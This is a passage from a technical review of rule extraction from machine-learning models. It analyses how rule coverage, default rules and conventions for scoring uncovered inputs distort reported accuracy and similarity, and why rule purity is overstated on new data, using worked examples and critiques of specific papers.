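| Number of rules | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Conditions in the longest rule | 4 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

They call the pattern in the first two columns the "high accuracy-low coverage problem". In the most extreme case, IDS was 81% accurate on a set of census records, but its rules covered only 6% of the people. The rules could have contributed at most 6 of the 81 percentage points, so at least 75 came from the default. A reader who saw only the accuracy could easily credit it to the rules.

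Coverage for IDS varied widely around its average, from 6% on the census records to 89% on one of the two medical tasks. In its usual form for two classes, RIPPER produces rules for one class and leaves the other to the default. Its average of 31% may therefore partly reflect how common the class with rules was, as in Craven's example.

GRA and GDY make coverage the objective and turn the other qualities into limits. The user chooses four numbers, and the method looks for the rule set with the largest coverage such that:

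- each rule has a purity of at least α, so that at least this share of the inputs it covers have its label
- no rule has more than δ conditions
- the set has at most γ rules
- no rule shares more than a fraction β of its inputs with any other rule in the set

GRA starts with all the rules that satisfy the first two limits. It picks the one with the largest cover, deletes every rule that shares more than β of its inputs with the chosen one, and repeats until it has γ rules or none remain. On the flight data it would pick the evening rule first. The snow rule shares 40 of its 100 flights with the evening rule, and the turnaround rule shares 80 of its 200, so each has a 40% overlap. If β is 50%, both can stay and coverage reaches 46%, but if β is 30%, GRA deletes both and coverage stops at 30%. A strict limit on overlap makes the rules easier to read separately but can leave more inputs to the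 default. GDY replaces the limit with a penalty on average overlap, which makes it faster when there are many candidate rules.

IDS, GRA and GDY all chose rules from the same pool, which came from an ensemble of decision trees. The pool contained enough good rules to cover nearly all inputs, so the low coverage of IDS came from how it selected them. This is the most convincing part of the comparison. DefragTrees had already achieved high coverage, but its rules were less accurate and longer, with up to 23 conditions on a set of spam emails.

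The paper also gives a proof that GRA always achieves at least a certain fraction of the best possible coverage, but the proof has a gap. It assumes that a new rule shares at most β of its inputs with all the earlier rules combined. The algorithm only limits what the new rule shares with each earlier rule separately, so with β at 40%, a rule could share 40% of its inputs with one earlier rule and a different 40% with another. The measured results do not depend on this proof.

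These methods all learned their rules from data or tree ensembles, not from neural networks, so the 35% and 31% figures don't estimate how much extracted rules usually cover. But the arithmetic of the default rule is the same wherever the rules come from, so readers could miss the same problem in a paper on extracted rules that reports only accuracy and similarity.

### Rules from language models

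In language models, each rule may cover only a tiny share of the inputs. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. The model's attention heads carry information from earlier words in a text to the current one. For each head, the researchers trained a second network to break the head's output into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then looked for rules that predict when a given feature is active, so the rules describe one internal part of the model, not the text it produces.

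The main kind of rule, a skip-gram, requires one pattern at the current word and another earlier in the text. One feature in the first layer is active mostly when the current word is "then" and "If" came before it, so a single rule describes it well. Most features need around a hundred rules. If a hundred rules together covered every case in which a feature was active, each would add only 1% of those cases on average, and the feature may be active in well under 1% of texts. A filter that drops rules with low individual coverage, like the one in *RLIE*, could therefore remove every rule for a feature.

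Friedman and colleagues scored the rules on held-out text by precision and recall. Recall is the share of cases with an active feature on which at least one rule fires, which is coverage within one class. Precision is the share of firings on which the feature is active. Recall rose as they added rules, but later layers needed more rules and still scored worse. Half the test examples were those where the feature was most active, and the rest were random examples where it was inactive. This sample leaves weaker activations untested, and recall on it does not measure the share of ordinary text that the rules cover. The paper also assigns a precision of 1 to rules that never fire, so high precision means little unless recall is reported too.

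A skip-gram can also fire when other text suppresses the feature it describes. For example, one feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", but the word "twitter" earlier in the text suppresses it. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that match a skip-gram also contain a distracting feature such as "twitter", and the feature the skip-gram describes tends to be less active on them.

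Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, extracted rules from a language model that sorts tweets into four emotions. For each emotion, they chose the 15 most informative units in a layer and recorded which of them were on for each tweet. Each distinct pattern they recorded became a rule, which covers exactly one of the 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible patterns for that emotion. A tweet has only one pattern for each emotion, so the rules for one emotion cannot overlap, and here their coverages can be added. Geng and colleagues then used a decision-tree learner to shorten the rules to about five conditions. Dropping ten of the 15 conditions lets a rule cover 1,024 patterns instead of one.

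Even after this, the final layer needed 114 rules for the four emotions. The rules were 80.58% accurate and the model 80.59%. For sadness, the best rule accounted for much of the accuracy, while the others handled outliers and subtler cases. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to coverage, because a few rules may account for most of it.

Instead of narrow rules, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *J-Miner*, use a single scorecard that answers every input. They start from language models that they trained further to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam. They look for internal signals that they can name after words, such as "click" and "cash", and record whether each signal is present. The scorecard adds a constant to the weights of the signals that are present, and outputs one label if the total is above zero and the other if it is not. On held-out texts from six two-class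 tasks, its average similarity to the original model was 76.7% with one signal and 88.8% with sixteen. With sixteen, similarity ranged from 75.0% for sarcasm to 98.3% for spam.

Gao and colleagues also trained a small separate model to predict the signals from the text. Their "Cover" figure is the share of texts on which that model's errors provably cannot change the scorecard's output, which is different from coverage in the usual sense. The scorecard's usual coverage is 100%, since it always produces an answer. But when none of the sixteen signals is present, only the constant is left, so every such text gets the same label, as it would under a default rule. The share of texts with at least one signal present would be a fairer figure to compare with the coverage of a rule set.

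## What is gained and lost when coverage changes

When a default rule or a fallback model answers the inputs on which no rule fires, total accuracy is an average of two accuracies, weighted by coverage:

total accuracy = coverage × covered accuracy + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on uncovered inputs

Similarity splits in the same way:

total similarity = coverage × covered similarity + (1 − coverage) × similarity on uncovered inputs

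Suppose the rules cover 800 of 1,000 patients and match the network on 720 of those, so covered similarity is 90%. A default rule classifies the other 200 and matches the network on 140, or 70%. Total similarity is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 86%.

This is only arithmetic, so it holds for any rules and any data, provided that every term refers to the same inputs and the same labels. It also works backwards. Papers often give coverage, covered accuracy and total accuracy but not how well the fallback did, which a reader can then calculate:

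accuracy on uncovered inputs = (total accuracy − coverage × covered accuracy) / (1 − coverage)

An absurd result means that the published figures do not belong together.

### Three ways to score an uncovered input

An evaluator can count an uncovered input as an error, leave it out, or score the output of the default rule or fallback model. Counting it as an error sets the last term of the formula to zero. Total similarity is then coverage times covered similarity, so it cannot exceed coverage. An evaluator who leaves uncovered inputs out reports only covered similarity.

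The choice of convention can decide which rule set looks best. The table adds a narrower and a broader rule set for the same 1,000 patients. The last three columns give the similarity under each convention.

| | Patients covered | Rules match network | Default matches network | Uncovered = error | Left out | Default answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 500 | 480 | 360 of 500 | 48.0% | 96.0% | 84.0% |
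| Medium | 800 | 720 | 140 of 200 | 72.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% |
| Broad | 950 | 798 | 30 of 50 | 79.8% | 84.0% | 82.8% |

The narrow rule set ranks last, first or second depending on how uncovered patients are counted, and each convention puts a different set first. Leaving those patients out makes sense if a doctor will see them anyway, but a method can then raise its score by deleting all but its safest rules. Giving them a default answer describes the system as people would use it, but the score then includes matches that the rules had no part in.

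Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021) report an extreme case in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*. Two of the methods tested in the paper found no rules on the simpler artificial task that Trieu and Son also used, and returned only a default label. That label still matched the network on 53% of inputs. Similarity is 0% if uncovered inputs count as errors, and undefined if they are left out.

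Sabbatini and Calegari, in *Symbolic Knowledge Quality Evaluation with WInd* (2025), treat coverage as a separate quality, whether or not the answers are right, and combine it with performance and readability using weights that the user sets. Their score also penalises large rule sets. Without that penalty, the score is e to the power −(3φp² + 8ξu²), where p is the share of wrong answers, u is the share of inputs without an answer, and φ and ξ are the user's weights. If performance is measured by covered similarity and the weights are equal, the broad set scores 0.91, the medium set 0.70 and the narrow set 0.13. The medium set scores highest only if φ is more than six times ξ, and the narrow set only if φ is more than about 67 times ξ. The formula makes the user's priorities explicit, but the user still has to choose them, and the constants 3 and 8 already favour coverage heavily.

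### Five extraction methods compared in 2021

The choice of convention also matters on real data. Vilone and Longo (2021), in *A Quantitative Evaluation of Global, Rule-Based Explanations of Post-Hoc, Model Agnostic Methods*, trained networks on 15 public data sets and extracted rules with five methods that treat the network as a black box. They divided the number of inputs on which the rules and the network agree by the total number of inputs, so an input for which the rules give no answer counts as a disagreement.

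Counting uncovered inputs as mismatches greatly lowers the similarity of rules from REFNE, a method that Zhou and colleagues published in 2003. REFNE allows at most three conditions per rule, and in this experiment it also discarded rules whose similarity was below 50%. On records of a bank's marketing campaign, its rules covered 1.02% of the inputs and had a similarity of 1.02%. They must have matched the network on practically every input they covered, so measuring similarity on only those inputs would have raised it from 1% to about 100%.

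On sensor readings that show whether a room is occupied, REFNE moves from fourth place to first:

| | Coverage | Similarity, uncovered = error | Covered similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5Rule-PANE | 100% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| TREPAN | 100% | 95.9% | 95.9% |
| RxREN | 98.4% | 71.4% | 72.6% |
| REFNE | 69.9% | 69.6% | 99.6% |
| RxNCM | 67.3% | 57.3% | 85.1% |

Vilone and Longo ranked the methods on eight metrics: coverage, similarity, accuracy, resistance to small changes in the inputs, the number of rules, their length, their overlap, and the share of classes with a rule. They then applied the Friedman test, which checks whether some methods rank consistently higher than others, and found no significant difference on 14 of the 15 data sets. On the other, about credit card defaults, they found weak evidence that REFNE was the worst. They concluded that no method is always superior.

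That conclusion depends on giving all eight metrics equal weight. C4.5Rule-PANE, which has the network label real and random inputs and then learns rules from them, covered every input and had the highest similarity on all 15 data sets. But it produced between 397 and 150,534 rules, while TREPAN never produced more than nine. A user who cares only about similarity would clearly prefer C4.5Rule-PANE, while one who needs to read the rules would clearly prefer TREPAN. The statistical test also had only eight rankings per data set, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

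### Editing the rules

Some effects of editing a rule set are certain. If one removes a condition from a rule, the rule still fires wherever it fired before, and perhaps on other inputs too. Coverage therefore cannot fall. The same reasoning gives the other entries:

| Edit | Coverage | Inputs with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a condition | Same or higher | Same or more |
| Add a condition | Same or lower | Same or fewer |
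| Add a rule | Same or higher | Same or more |
| Remove a rule | Same or lower | Same or fewer |

These effects hold on any data, as long as the edit leaves every rule's conclusion unchanged. They apply to ordinary rules, which require all their conditions. But if a rule requires "at least 3 of these 4 conditions", adding a fifth condition to the list makes the rule easier to meet.

When coverage changes, accuracy and similarity can each rise or fall. In the flight example, the turnaround rule fires on 200 of the 1,000 seen flights. Of those 200, 68% were delayed, so the rule is right about 136 of them. Suppose the rule would fire on 320 flights without its limit on turnaround time. Other rules already covered 50 of the 120 extra flights, and no rule covered the remaining 70, so coverage rises from 46% to 53%.

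If 60 of the extra flights were delayed, the rule's purity falls to 196/320, or 61%, which still looks tolerable. But suppose only 30 of the 70 newly covered flights were delayed. The default rule was right about the other 40 and the wider rule is right about 30, so these flights alone lower total accuracy by one percentage point.

In general, when a share m of the inputs passes from the fallback to the rules, total accuracy changes by:

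m × (accuracy of the rules on those inputs − accuracy of the fallback on those inputs)

When rules are extended to new inputs, covered accuracy rises only if the rules do better on those inputs than on the ones they already covered. Total accuracy rises if the rules do better on the new inputs than the fallback did, so one measure can rise while the other falls. For example, if the rules are right on 90% of the old inputs and 80% of the new ones, and the fallback was right on 70% of the new ones, covered accuracy falls and total accuracy rises. The same reasoning applies to similarity.

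An edit can also change answers on inputs where the same rules fire as before. Suppose that when rules conflict, the one with the highest purity takes precedence. The evening rule predicts "on time" and is right 65% of the time. The original turnaround rule predicts "delayed" and is right 68% of the time, so it takes precedence. Widening it lowers its purity to 61%, which puts it below the evening rule. The 70 seen flights on which only these two rules fire therefore switch from "delayed" to "on time".

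Removing the snow rule from the original set lowers coverage from 46% to 42%, because no other rule covers 40 of its 100 flights. Under the same procedure, those 40 flights switch to "on time", as do the 30 that the snow rule shared only with the evening rule. The other 30 remain "delayed" because of the turnaround rule. The snow rule was right about 72 flights, and at most 30 of those answers stay the same. So at least 42 of the 70 changed answers were right before and are now wrong. At most 28 were wrong and are now right, so we can tell without rerunning the rules that total accuracy must fall by at least 1.4 points.

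### How Bern2Edge chooses its rules

*Bern2Edge* lets the user adjust the balance between coverage and accuracy. It first trains a small network to imitate a larger one. Each unit in the small network learns its own activation curve, which is a polynomial. The method then divides the unit's input range at the curve's peaks, valleys and changes of curvature, and at evenly spaced points. Each interval can serve as a condition, such as "this unit's weighted sum of the features lies between 1.2 and 1.9".

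The method then builds and selects rules from these conditions:

1. It tries every rule with one condition and gives it the label that the network most often predicts for the seen inputs it covers. Purity here measures agreement with the network, not with the true label.
2. It keeps rules that reach a purity threshold and cover enough inputs. In the experiments on census records, the thresholds were 85% and five inputs.
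3. It extends each impure rule with a condition from another unit. Of the possible extensions, it keeps the one with the largest cover that is pure enough and the one with the largest cover overall. The second can grow further, up to three conditions on the census records.
4. It selects rules from this pool one at a time, starting with a strict purity requirement and then relaxing it. As the requirement loosens, a rule must add more new coverage to qualify.

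At each step it picks the rule with the highest score:

score = newly covered inputs − α × overlap with selected rules of the same label − β × overlap with selected rules of other labels

The redundancy penalty α has the larger effect. For example, one candidate rule might cover 100 new inputs but share 150 with selected rules of its own label, while another covers only 40 new inputs with no overlap. With α at 0.5, their scores are 25 and 40, so the second rule scores higher. With α at 0.1, their scores are 85 and 40, so the first does. A low penalty favours broad rules even if they overlap with one another.

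When rules conflict on an input, the rule with the highest purity on the seen data determines the label. If no rule fires, a decision tree at most four tests deep assigns the label. The method trains this tree only on seen inputs that the rules do not cover.

### More coverage, lower accuracy

The census task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a network with 16 hidden units, lowering the redundancy penalty from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the number of rules from 37 to 45 and coverage from 78.2% to 91.5%. Covered accuracy fell from 86.8% to 84.5%, and total accuracy from 82.6% to 81.7%. The network's own accuracy was 84.3%.

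The share of all inputs that the rules got right, which is coverage multiplied by accuracy on covered inputs, rose from 67.9% to 77.3%. That is a gain of 9.4 percentage points, while coverage grew by 13.3 points. If their answers on the inputs already covered stayed about the same, the rules were right on only 71% of the added inputs.

This can happen even though every rule has to be 85% pure, partly because purity counts all the inputs a rule covers, including those that other rules already handle. A rule that is right on 57 of 60 already covered inputs and 28 of 40 newly covered ones is 85% pure overall, but only 70% pure on the newly covered ones. A threshold on just the newly covered inputs would be a better guard. Purity is also measured against the network's labels on seen data, so a rule's accuracy against true labels on new data may be different.

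The fallback's correct answers fell from 14.7% of all inputs to 4.4%, a loss of 10.3 points. The rules gained only 9.4 points, so total accuracy dropped.

*Bern2Edge* reports the same pattern for all five networks tested. The last column below follows from the other columns and is not in the paper.

| Hidden units | Redundancy penalty | Coverage | Covered accuracy | Total accuracy | Implied accuracy on uncovered inputs |
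|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 78.2% | 86.8% | 82.6% | 67.5% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 91.5% | 84.5% | 81.7% | 51.6% |
| 32 | 0.5 | 84.9% | 87.2% | 83.2% | 60.7% |
| 32 | 0.1 | 94.0% | 85.3% | 82.1% | 32.0% |
| 128 | 0.5 | 89.5% | 85.9% | 82.8% | 56.4% |
| 128 | 0.1 | 95.8% | 85.3% | 82.0% | 6.7% |
| 16 + 8 | 0.5 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 83.1% | 63.2% |
| 16 + 8 | 0.1 | 89.9% | 86.3% | 82.3% | 46.7% |
| 32 + 16 | 0.5 | 77.6% | 87.2% | 82.8% | 67.6% |
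| 32 + 16 | 0.1 | 91.3% | 85.1% | 81.8% | 47.2% |

The first row is plausible, since the uncovered inputs are probably the hard ones, but the row for 128 units and a penalty of 0.1 is not. The rules covered 95.8% of inputs and were right on 85.3% of those, which is 81.7% of all inputs. The tree answered the other 4.2% and added only 0.3 percentage points, so it would have been right about 7% of the time, or between 3% and 10% allowing for rounding in the published figures. With two classes, reversing every answer of such a tree would make it right more than 90% of the time. A tree that outputs the most common label among similar seen inputs should not do so badly, and the 32% for the network with 32 units is only slightly more believable.

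The columns therefore cannot all describe the same inputs and labels. Perhaps the researchers measured coverage and covered accuracy before simplifying the rules for the hardware, and total accuracy afterwards. The trade-off between coverage and covered accuracy is fairly credible, because it appears in every pair of rows and does not depend on total accuracy. The fall in total accuracy is less credible. If the tree had been right on 72% of uncovered inputs at both settings, the totals for the network with 16 units would have been almost the same, at 83.6% and 83.4%.

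The penalty β on conflicts matters less. With 32 hidden units and α at 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 1 cut the number of conflicting inputs from 308 to 156, while coverage fell only from 94.0% to 92.6%. Accuracy on covered inputs changed by 0.6 points.

### The network as its own fallback

The 72% comes from a separate comparison of four fallbacks for the rules from the network with 32 hidden units. The figures for accuracy and similarity on uncovered inputs are:

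| Fallback | Accuracy on uncovered inputs | Similarity on uncovered inputs | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 72.1% | 87.7% | 83.02% |
| The full network | 71.9% | 100% | 82.91% |
| A smaller network | 71.3% | 90.5% | 82.23% |
| Linear regression | 67.4% | 84.1% | 81.67% |

The full network has perfect similarity to itself on the uncovered inputs, but it is no more accurate there than a tree with four levels. The two disagree on 12.3% of these inputs, and each is right in about half of those cases. *Bern2Edge* takes this as a sign that the uncovered inputs are hard for any model. They are certainly harder for this network, whose accuracy on all inputs is higher, at 84.4%. A comparison with a tree trained on all the inputs would have shown how much the rules contribute.

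The total accuracies don't fit here either. The rules cover 84.9% of the inputs with 87.2% accuracy, so a tree that is right on 72.1% of the rest should bring the total to 84.9%, not the published 83.0%. The gaps between fallbacks are also too large. The rules are the same for every fallback, so the tree's lead of 0.8 points over the smaller network on 15% of the inputs should add about 0.1 points to the total, but the published difference is 0.8 points.

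This makes it difficult to say whether the rules are as accurate as the network on the inputs they cover. The paper argues that they are, because their accuracy on covered inputs exceeds the network's accuracy. But it uses the network's accuracy on all inputs, including the hard ones that the rules don't cover, when a fair comparison would use covered inputs only. The 71.9% accuracy on uncovered inputs implies that the network's accuracy on covered inputs is about 86.7%, half a point below the rules. The total accuracies, however, imply that the rules are about 1.8 points less accurate than the network on covered inputs. With the full network as fallback, the system can differ from the network only on those inputs, yet its total accuracy is 1.5 points lower.

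Using the network as the fallback raises total similarity without explaining any more of the network's behaviour. In this example, replacing the tree with the network would add 0.151 × 12.3, or about 1.9 points. Even an empty rule set would have a total similarity of 100%, because the network would answer every case. When the network is the fallback, only coverage and covered similarity together show how much of its behaviour the rules reproduce.

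*Hybrid Predictive Model* (2019) checks one set of rules for the positive class, then another for the negative class, and sends the remaining inputs to the black-box model. The goal is to give as many people as possible a decision with a readable reason, with little loss of accuracy. *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (2018) therefore includes coverage, which it calls "transparency", in the objective along with accuracy and simplicity. If the weight on simplicity is too large, the best solution has no rules.

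Weights of this kind do not let the user choose a particular coverage. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) reran this method with different random seeds and found that coverage varied so much between runs that raising its weight did not reliably increase it. On the census records, coverage jumped from 0% to 50% when the weight reached about 0.01. *Bern2Edge* calls the effect of its own penalties predictable, but it trained only one network for each configuration, so it could not detect variation between runs.

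### Which inputs does a similarity score count?

*Bern2Edge* compares its method with three earlier ones on MAGIC, a set of 19,020 telescope records with ten features and two classes. DeepRED and REM-D work backwards through the network, replacing each condition on a unit with rules about the previous layer, so the number of combinations can grow exponentially. ECLAIRE, the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, learns rules that predict the network's output directly from each hidden layer. It then translates each rule's conditions as a whole into tests on the inputs, pools the resulting rules and classifies by a vote among them.

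| | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Similarity printed in *Bern2Edge* | Similarity in the ECLAIRE paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED | 5,143 | 5.43 | 78.7% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| REM-D | 3,617 | 5.41 | 78.6% | 89.4% | 81.1% |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% | 87.4% |
| Bern2Edge, penalty 0.1 | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% | – |
| Bern2Edge, penalty 0.5 | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% | – |

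The similarity scores that *Bern2Edge* reports for the older methods do not match their source. They are identical to the figures that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues give for a different task, classifying breast tumours, so this is probably a copying error. It understates the new method's lead over ECLAIRE, which should be 4.4 points with the lower penalty, not 2.4.

A more serious problem is that the two papers' similarity figures may include different inputs. ECLAIRE assigns a default label when no rule fires, so its figure includes every input. *Bern2Edge* does not specify whether its figure includes uncovered inputs. Raising the redundancy penalty increases similarity from 91.8% to 94.6% while accuracy falls. On the census records, a higher penalty lowered coverage and made the remaining rules more accurate. The rise in similarity would make sense if similarity were measured only on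 covered inputs, but this doesn't prove that it was.

The comparison does not report coverage on MAGIC. Suppose it was 85%, as for one of the census networks, and that the 94.6% similarity was measured only on covered inputs. Counting uncovered inputs as errors would reduce similarity to 80.4%, below ECLAIRE's 87.4%. If a fallback handled the uncovered inputs and agreed with the network on 87.7% of them, as the tree did on the census records, similarity would be 93.6%. Without knowing the coverage and how uncovered inputs were counted, a reader cannot tell how large the new method's lead is.

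Bern2Edge's advantage in the number of rules is more secure, but the two methods' conditions are not comparable. A condition in ECLAIRE's rules compares one feature with a threshold, while one in Bern2Edge's MAGIC rules puts bounds on a weighted sum of up to three features. The average MAGIC rule has 1.86 conditions, so it may involve more than five weighted features, compared with fewer than four simple tests in the average ECLAIRE rule.

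## Why rules that fit the seen data do worse on new inputs

Rules usually do better on seen data than on unseen data, even when both come from the same population, for four main reasons. The rules may cover every seen input but miss some new ones. A rule may apply to so few seen inputs that getting them all right is weak evidence that it is accurate. A search through many possible rules tends to pick some that fit the seen data by chance. The extraction method may also delete rules that made no difference on the seen inputs but would have helped on new ones. A change of population can lower the scores further.

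### Gaps

Rules like those of Qiu and colleagues use ranges that run from the smallest to the largest value seen in the data. Such a rule applies to every input used to build it, but a new input can fall outside its ranges.

Suppose a rule spans n seen values of one continuous feature, and a new value comes from the same population. Put all n + 1 values in order. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the new value is equally likely to take any place in that order. It comes first with probability 1/(n + 1) and last with probability 1/(n + 1), and only in those two cases does it lie outside the range. The probability that it lies inside is therefore:

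1 − 2/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

An input with d features has to lie inside all d ranges. If the features are independent, the probabilities multiply:

expected coverage = ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ᵈ

When a rule is built from 50 seen inputs, a new input has a 49/51, or 96%, chance of falling within any single range. The chance of falling within every range drops to 85% for a rule with four ranges and 30% for a rule with thirty, even though both rules cover all 50 seen inputs.

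| Seen inputs in the rule | 1 feature | 4 features | 10 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96% | 85% | 67% | 30% |
| 200 | 99% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 98% | 94% |

For large n the formula is close to e to the power −2d/n, so coverage depends on the number of seen inputs per feature tested. A rule needs about 39 seen inputs for each feature it tests to cover 95% of new inputs.

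Real features are rarely independent. If thirty measurements always rose and fell together, they would act as one feature, and a rule built from 50 inputs would cover 96% of new ones. Coverage on most data sets is probably between 30% and 96%. An input that misses one rule's ranges may fall within those of a rule for another label. It then counts as covered, and the miss lowers similarity instead of coverage.

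Rules with open-ended conditions, such as "age above 50", can leave gaps too. *RCProb* (Obregon, 2026) gives an example with rules extracted from an ensemble of decision trees. The rules predict whether freezing warts with liquid nitrogen worked, using the records of 90 patients. Six rules covered all 72 seen patients but only 17 of the 18 held-out ones. None of the six covers patients aged 17 to 50 who waited more than 8.125 months for treatment, had a lesion of between 15 and 25 square millimetres, and had the wart type with the highest code. The default rule predicted success for the one held-out patient who fitted this description, but the treatment failed.

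### Perfect records on a few inputs

A rule that is right on all five of its supporting inputs has a purity of 100% on those inputs, but its purity in the whole population could be much lower. If its true purity is p, the rule gets all five right with probability p⁵, which is about 0.05 for p = 55%. The one-sided 95% lower bound on its true purity is therefore only about 55%, because a rule with a lower true purity would get all five right less than 5% of the time.

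For a rule that is right on all k of its supporting inputs, the bound is 0.05 to the power 1/k:

| Support, with every input right | Lower bound on true purity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 33 | 91% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Many rules with five supporting inputs are better than the bound suggests. But a rule's true purity can't exceed 100%, so an observed purity of 100% is either accurate or too high. Bern2Edge allowed rules with perfect purity on just five inputs, because that was its minimum per rule on the census records.

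When purity measures agreement with the network, researchers can test a rule further by generating realistic inputs that meet its conditions and having the network label them.

### Lucky rules

The 55% bound assumes that someone chose the rule before looking at its record. Extraction methods instead try many rules and keep those with the best records. Suppose a search tries 1,000 rules, each with five supporting inputs and each no better than a coin toss. Each rule has a 1 in 32 chance of being right on all five inputs, so about 31 of them will be. Those rules fit the seen data perfectly but will be right on only about half of new inputs.

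Jensen and Cohen (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons in Induction Algorithms*, attribute several failures of learning algorithms, including overfitting, to selecting the highest-scoring of many items without allowing for the number tried. One remedy they discuss is the Bonferroni adjustment, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of candidates. If the best of 1,000 rules is correct on five out of five examples, the adjustment reduces the lower bound on its accuracy from 55% to 14%.

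Even choosing a rule's label is a form of selection, because the label is picked to fit the most seen inputs. Suppose two labels are equally common in a region, and five seen inputs fall into it. The majority label among those five will fit 69% of them on average, but only 50% of new inputs. With 100 seen inputs, the majority label would fit about 54% of them. The effect of selection is therefore larger when a rule has small support. Without selection, purity measured on a small sample would be too high about as often as too low, and the errors would average out.

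Možina, Demšar and colleagues, in *Why Is Rule Learning Optimistic and How to Correct It*, measured the effect on artificial data, where they could calculate each rule's true purity. They generated 300 data sets with ten yes/no features, five of which had no connection with the label. For every combination of the other five, they drew a random probability for each label. They then searched each data set for the purest rule. These rules were all 100% pure on the data, but their true purity averaged 68%.

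A common correction, the m-estimate, adds m imaginary inputs to each rule, with labels in the same proportions as in the whole data set. If half of all inputs have the rule's label and m is 10, a rule that is right on five out of five inputs gets a purity of (5 + 5)/(5 + 10), or 67%. In the experiment, setting m to 50 cut the mean squared error of the purity estimates from 0.119 to 0.009. But the search still chose rules with an average true purity of 67%, no better than before. The correction also lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, so they were still too high for weak rules and were now too low for strong ones.

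Možina and colleagues therefore propose a correction that depends on the size of the search:

1. Calculate a statistic that measures how strongly the labels of the inputs a rule covers differ from those of the inputs it does not.
2. Shuffle the labels at random, so that no rule can have any real merit, and run the same search. Record the statistic of the best rule, and repeat this many times.
3. From these results, estimate the probability that a search through meaningless data would find a rule at least as good as the real one.
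4. Work out what purity would be equally surprising in a single rule that nobody had searched for, and use that as the corrected purity.

In one example, a search over a data set of 20 inputs, half of them positive, finds a rule that is right on eight of the ten inputs it covers. A result this extreme has a probability of about 0.6% for a rule chosen in advance, but about 9% for the best rule from a search. For a rule chosen in advance, being right on about 6.9 of the ten would have that same 9% probability, so the corrected purity is 69% instead of 80%.

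### Stated and held-out purity in extracted rules

Obregon checked the stated purity of extracted rules on 23 real data sets. The rules came from RuleCOSI+, an earlier method that turns an ensemble of trees into an ordered rule list and prints each rule's purity on the seen data as its probability. Of the 12,013 rules extracted from random forests, one type of ensemble, 72.6% had a printed probability of exactly 1.

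The table shows how far the rules' stated probabilities exceeded their accuracy on held-out inputs, grouped by how many of those inputs each rule classified. The last column gives the same figure for Obregon's new method, RCProb.

| Held-out inputs answered | RuleCOSI+, random forests | RuleCOSI+, boosted trees | RCProb, random forests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 19.3 points | 20.8 points | 13.1 points |
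| 10–29 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| 30–99 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| 100 or more | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Selection would produce this pattern, in which the excess is largest among rules that apply to few inputs. Obregon considers selection a plausible explanation but notes that the experiment did not isolate it. Part of the excess may also arise because the two figures are calculated from different groups of inputs. The stated probability includes every seen input that meets the rule's conditions, while the held-out figure includes only those inputs that no earlier rule in the list has classified. In the wart example, the six rules' supports add up to 86 for 72 patients, so the later rules' stated probabilities are based partly on patients whom earlier rules classify. The patients left for the later rules may be harder to classify, and these rules also tend to be used on few held-out inputs.

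All six wart rules have a stated probability of 1. The first predicts success for patients aged 50 or under who had treatment within 8.125 months. It was right for all 33 seen patients it covered and six of seven held-out ones. The second was right for all 22 seen patients it covered and six of eight held-out ones. Together, the six rules were right for 14 of the 17 held-out patients they covered. A single small test group proves little, since a rule with a true purity of 95% would make at least one mistake on seven patients about 30% of the time. But three mistakes on 17 patients are hard to reconcile with a stated probability of 1.

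RCProb replaces the raw purity with a mixture of two estimates. One adds the ensemble's probabilities for the region to the rule's count, much as the m-estimate adds imaginary inputs. The other combines evidence from each of the rule's conditions separately, which usually gives it more data. None of the resulting rules has a probability of exactly 1, and the first wart rule now has 0.956. For both types of ensemble, RCProb reduces the excess for rules that classify fewer than ten held-out inputs, but increases it by one to two points for rules that classify between 30 and 99. It also produces about 39% fewer rules. Obregon found no significant difference in how well the two methods classified new inputs, so better estimates of purity did not lead to better predictions, as in the experiment by Možina and colleagues.

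All these rules came from trees or directly from data, so the gaps may differ in size for rules extracted from neural networks. The cause is the same, though, because any method that keeps the purest of many candidate rules favors those that look pure partly by chance. This also happens when purity is measured against the network's labels, which makes the rules' similarity to the network look too high.

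### Deleting rules that no seen input needs

Rules that start as a perfect copy of the network can also lose similarity to it on new inputs. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents a decompositional method for networks with categorical features, such as colour, and the activation function that turns negative sums into zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output of such a network is a weighted sum of the inputs. The method finds the conditions that fix the state of each unit in the first layer, combines them for each unit in the next, and continues to the output. This produces a complete list of rules for one label, and inputs that match none of them get the other label. The full list matches the network on every possible input.

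In their example, a network decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The method finds two rules for "ripe", one for red medium tomatoes and one for red big tomatoes. If the seen data include no red big tomatoes, the second rule has no support, and deleting it changes nothing on the seen data. But the rules would then label a new red big tomato "not ripe", whereas the network would label it "ripe".

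Lal and Mithal measured this effect on four standard data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. They compared the full list with a shorter one that kept only the rules with at least one supporting input in the training data:

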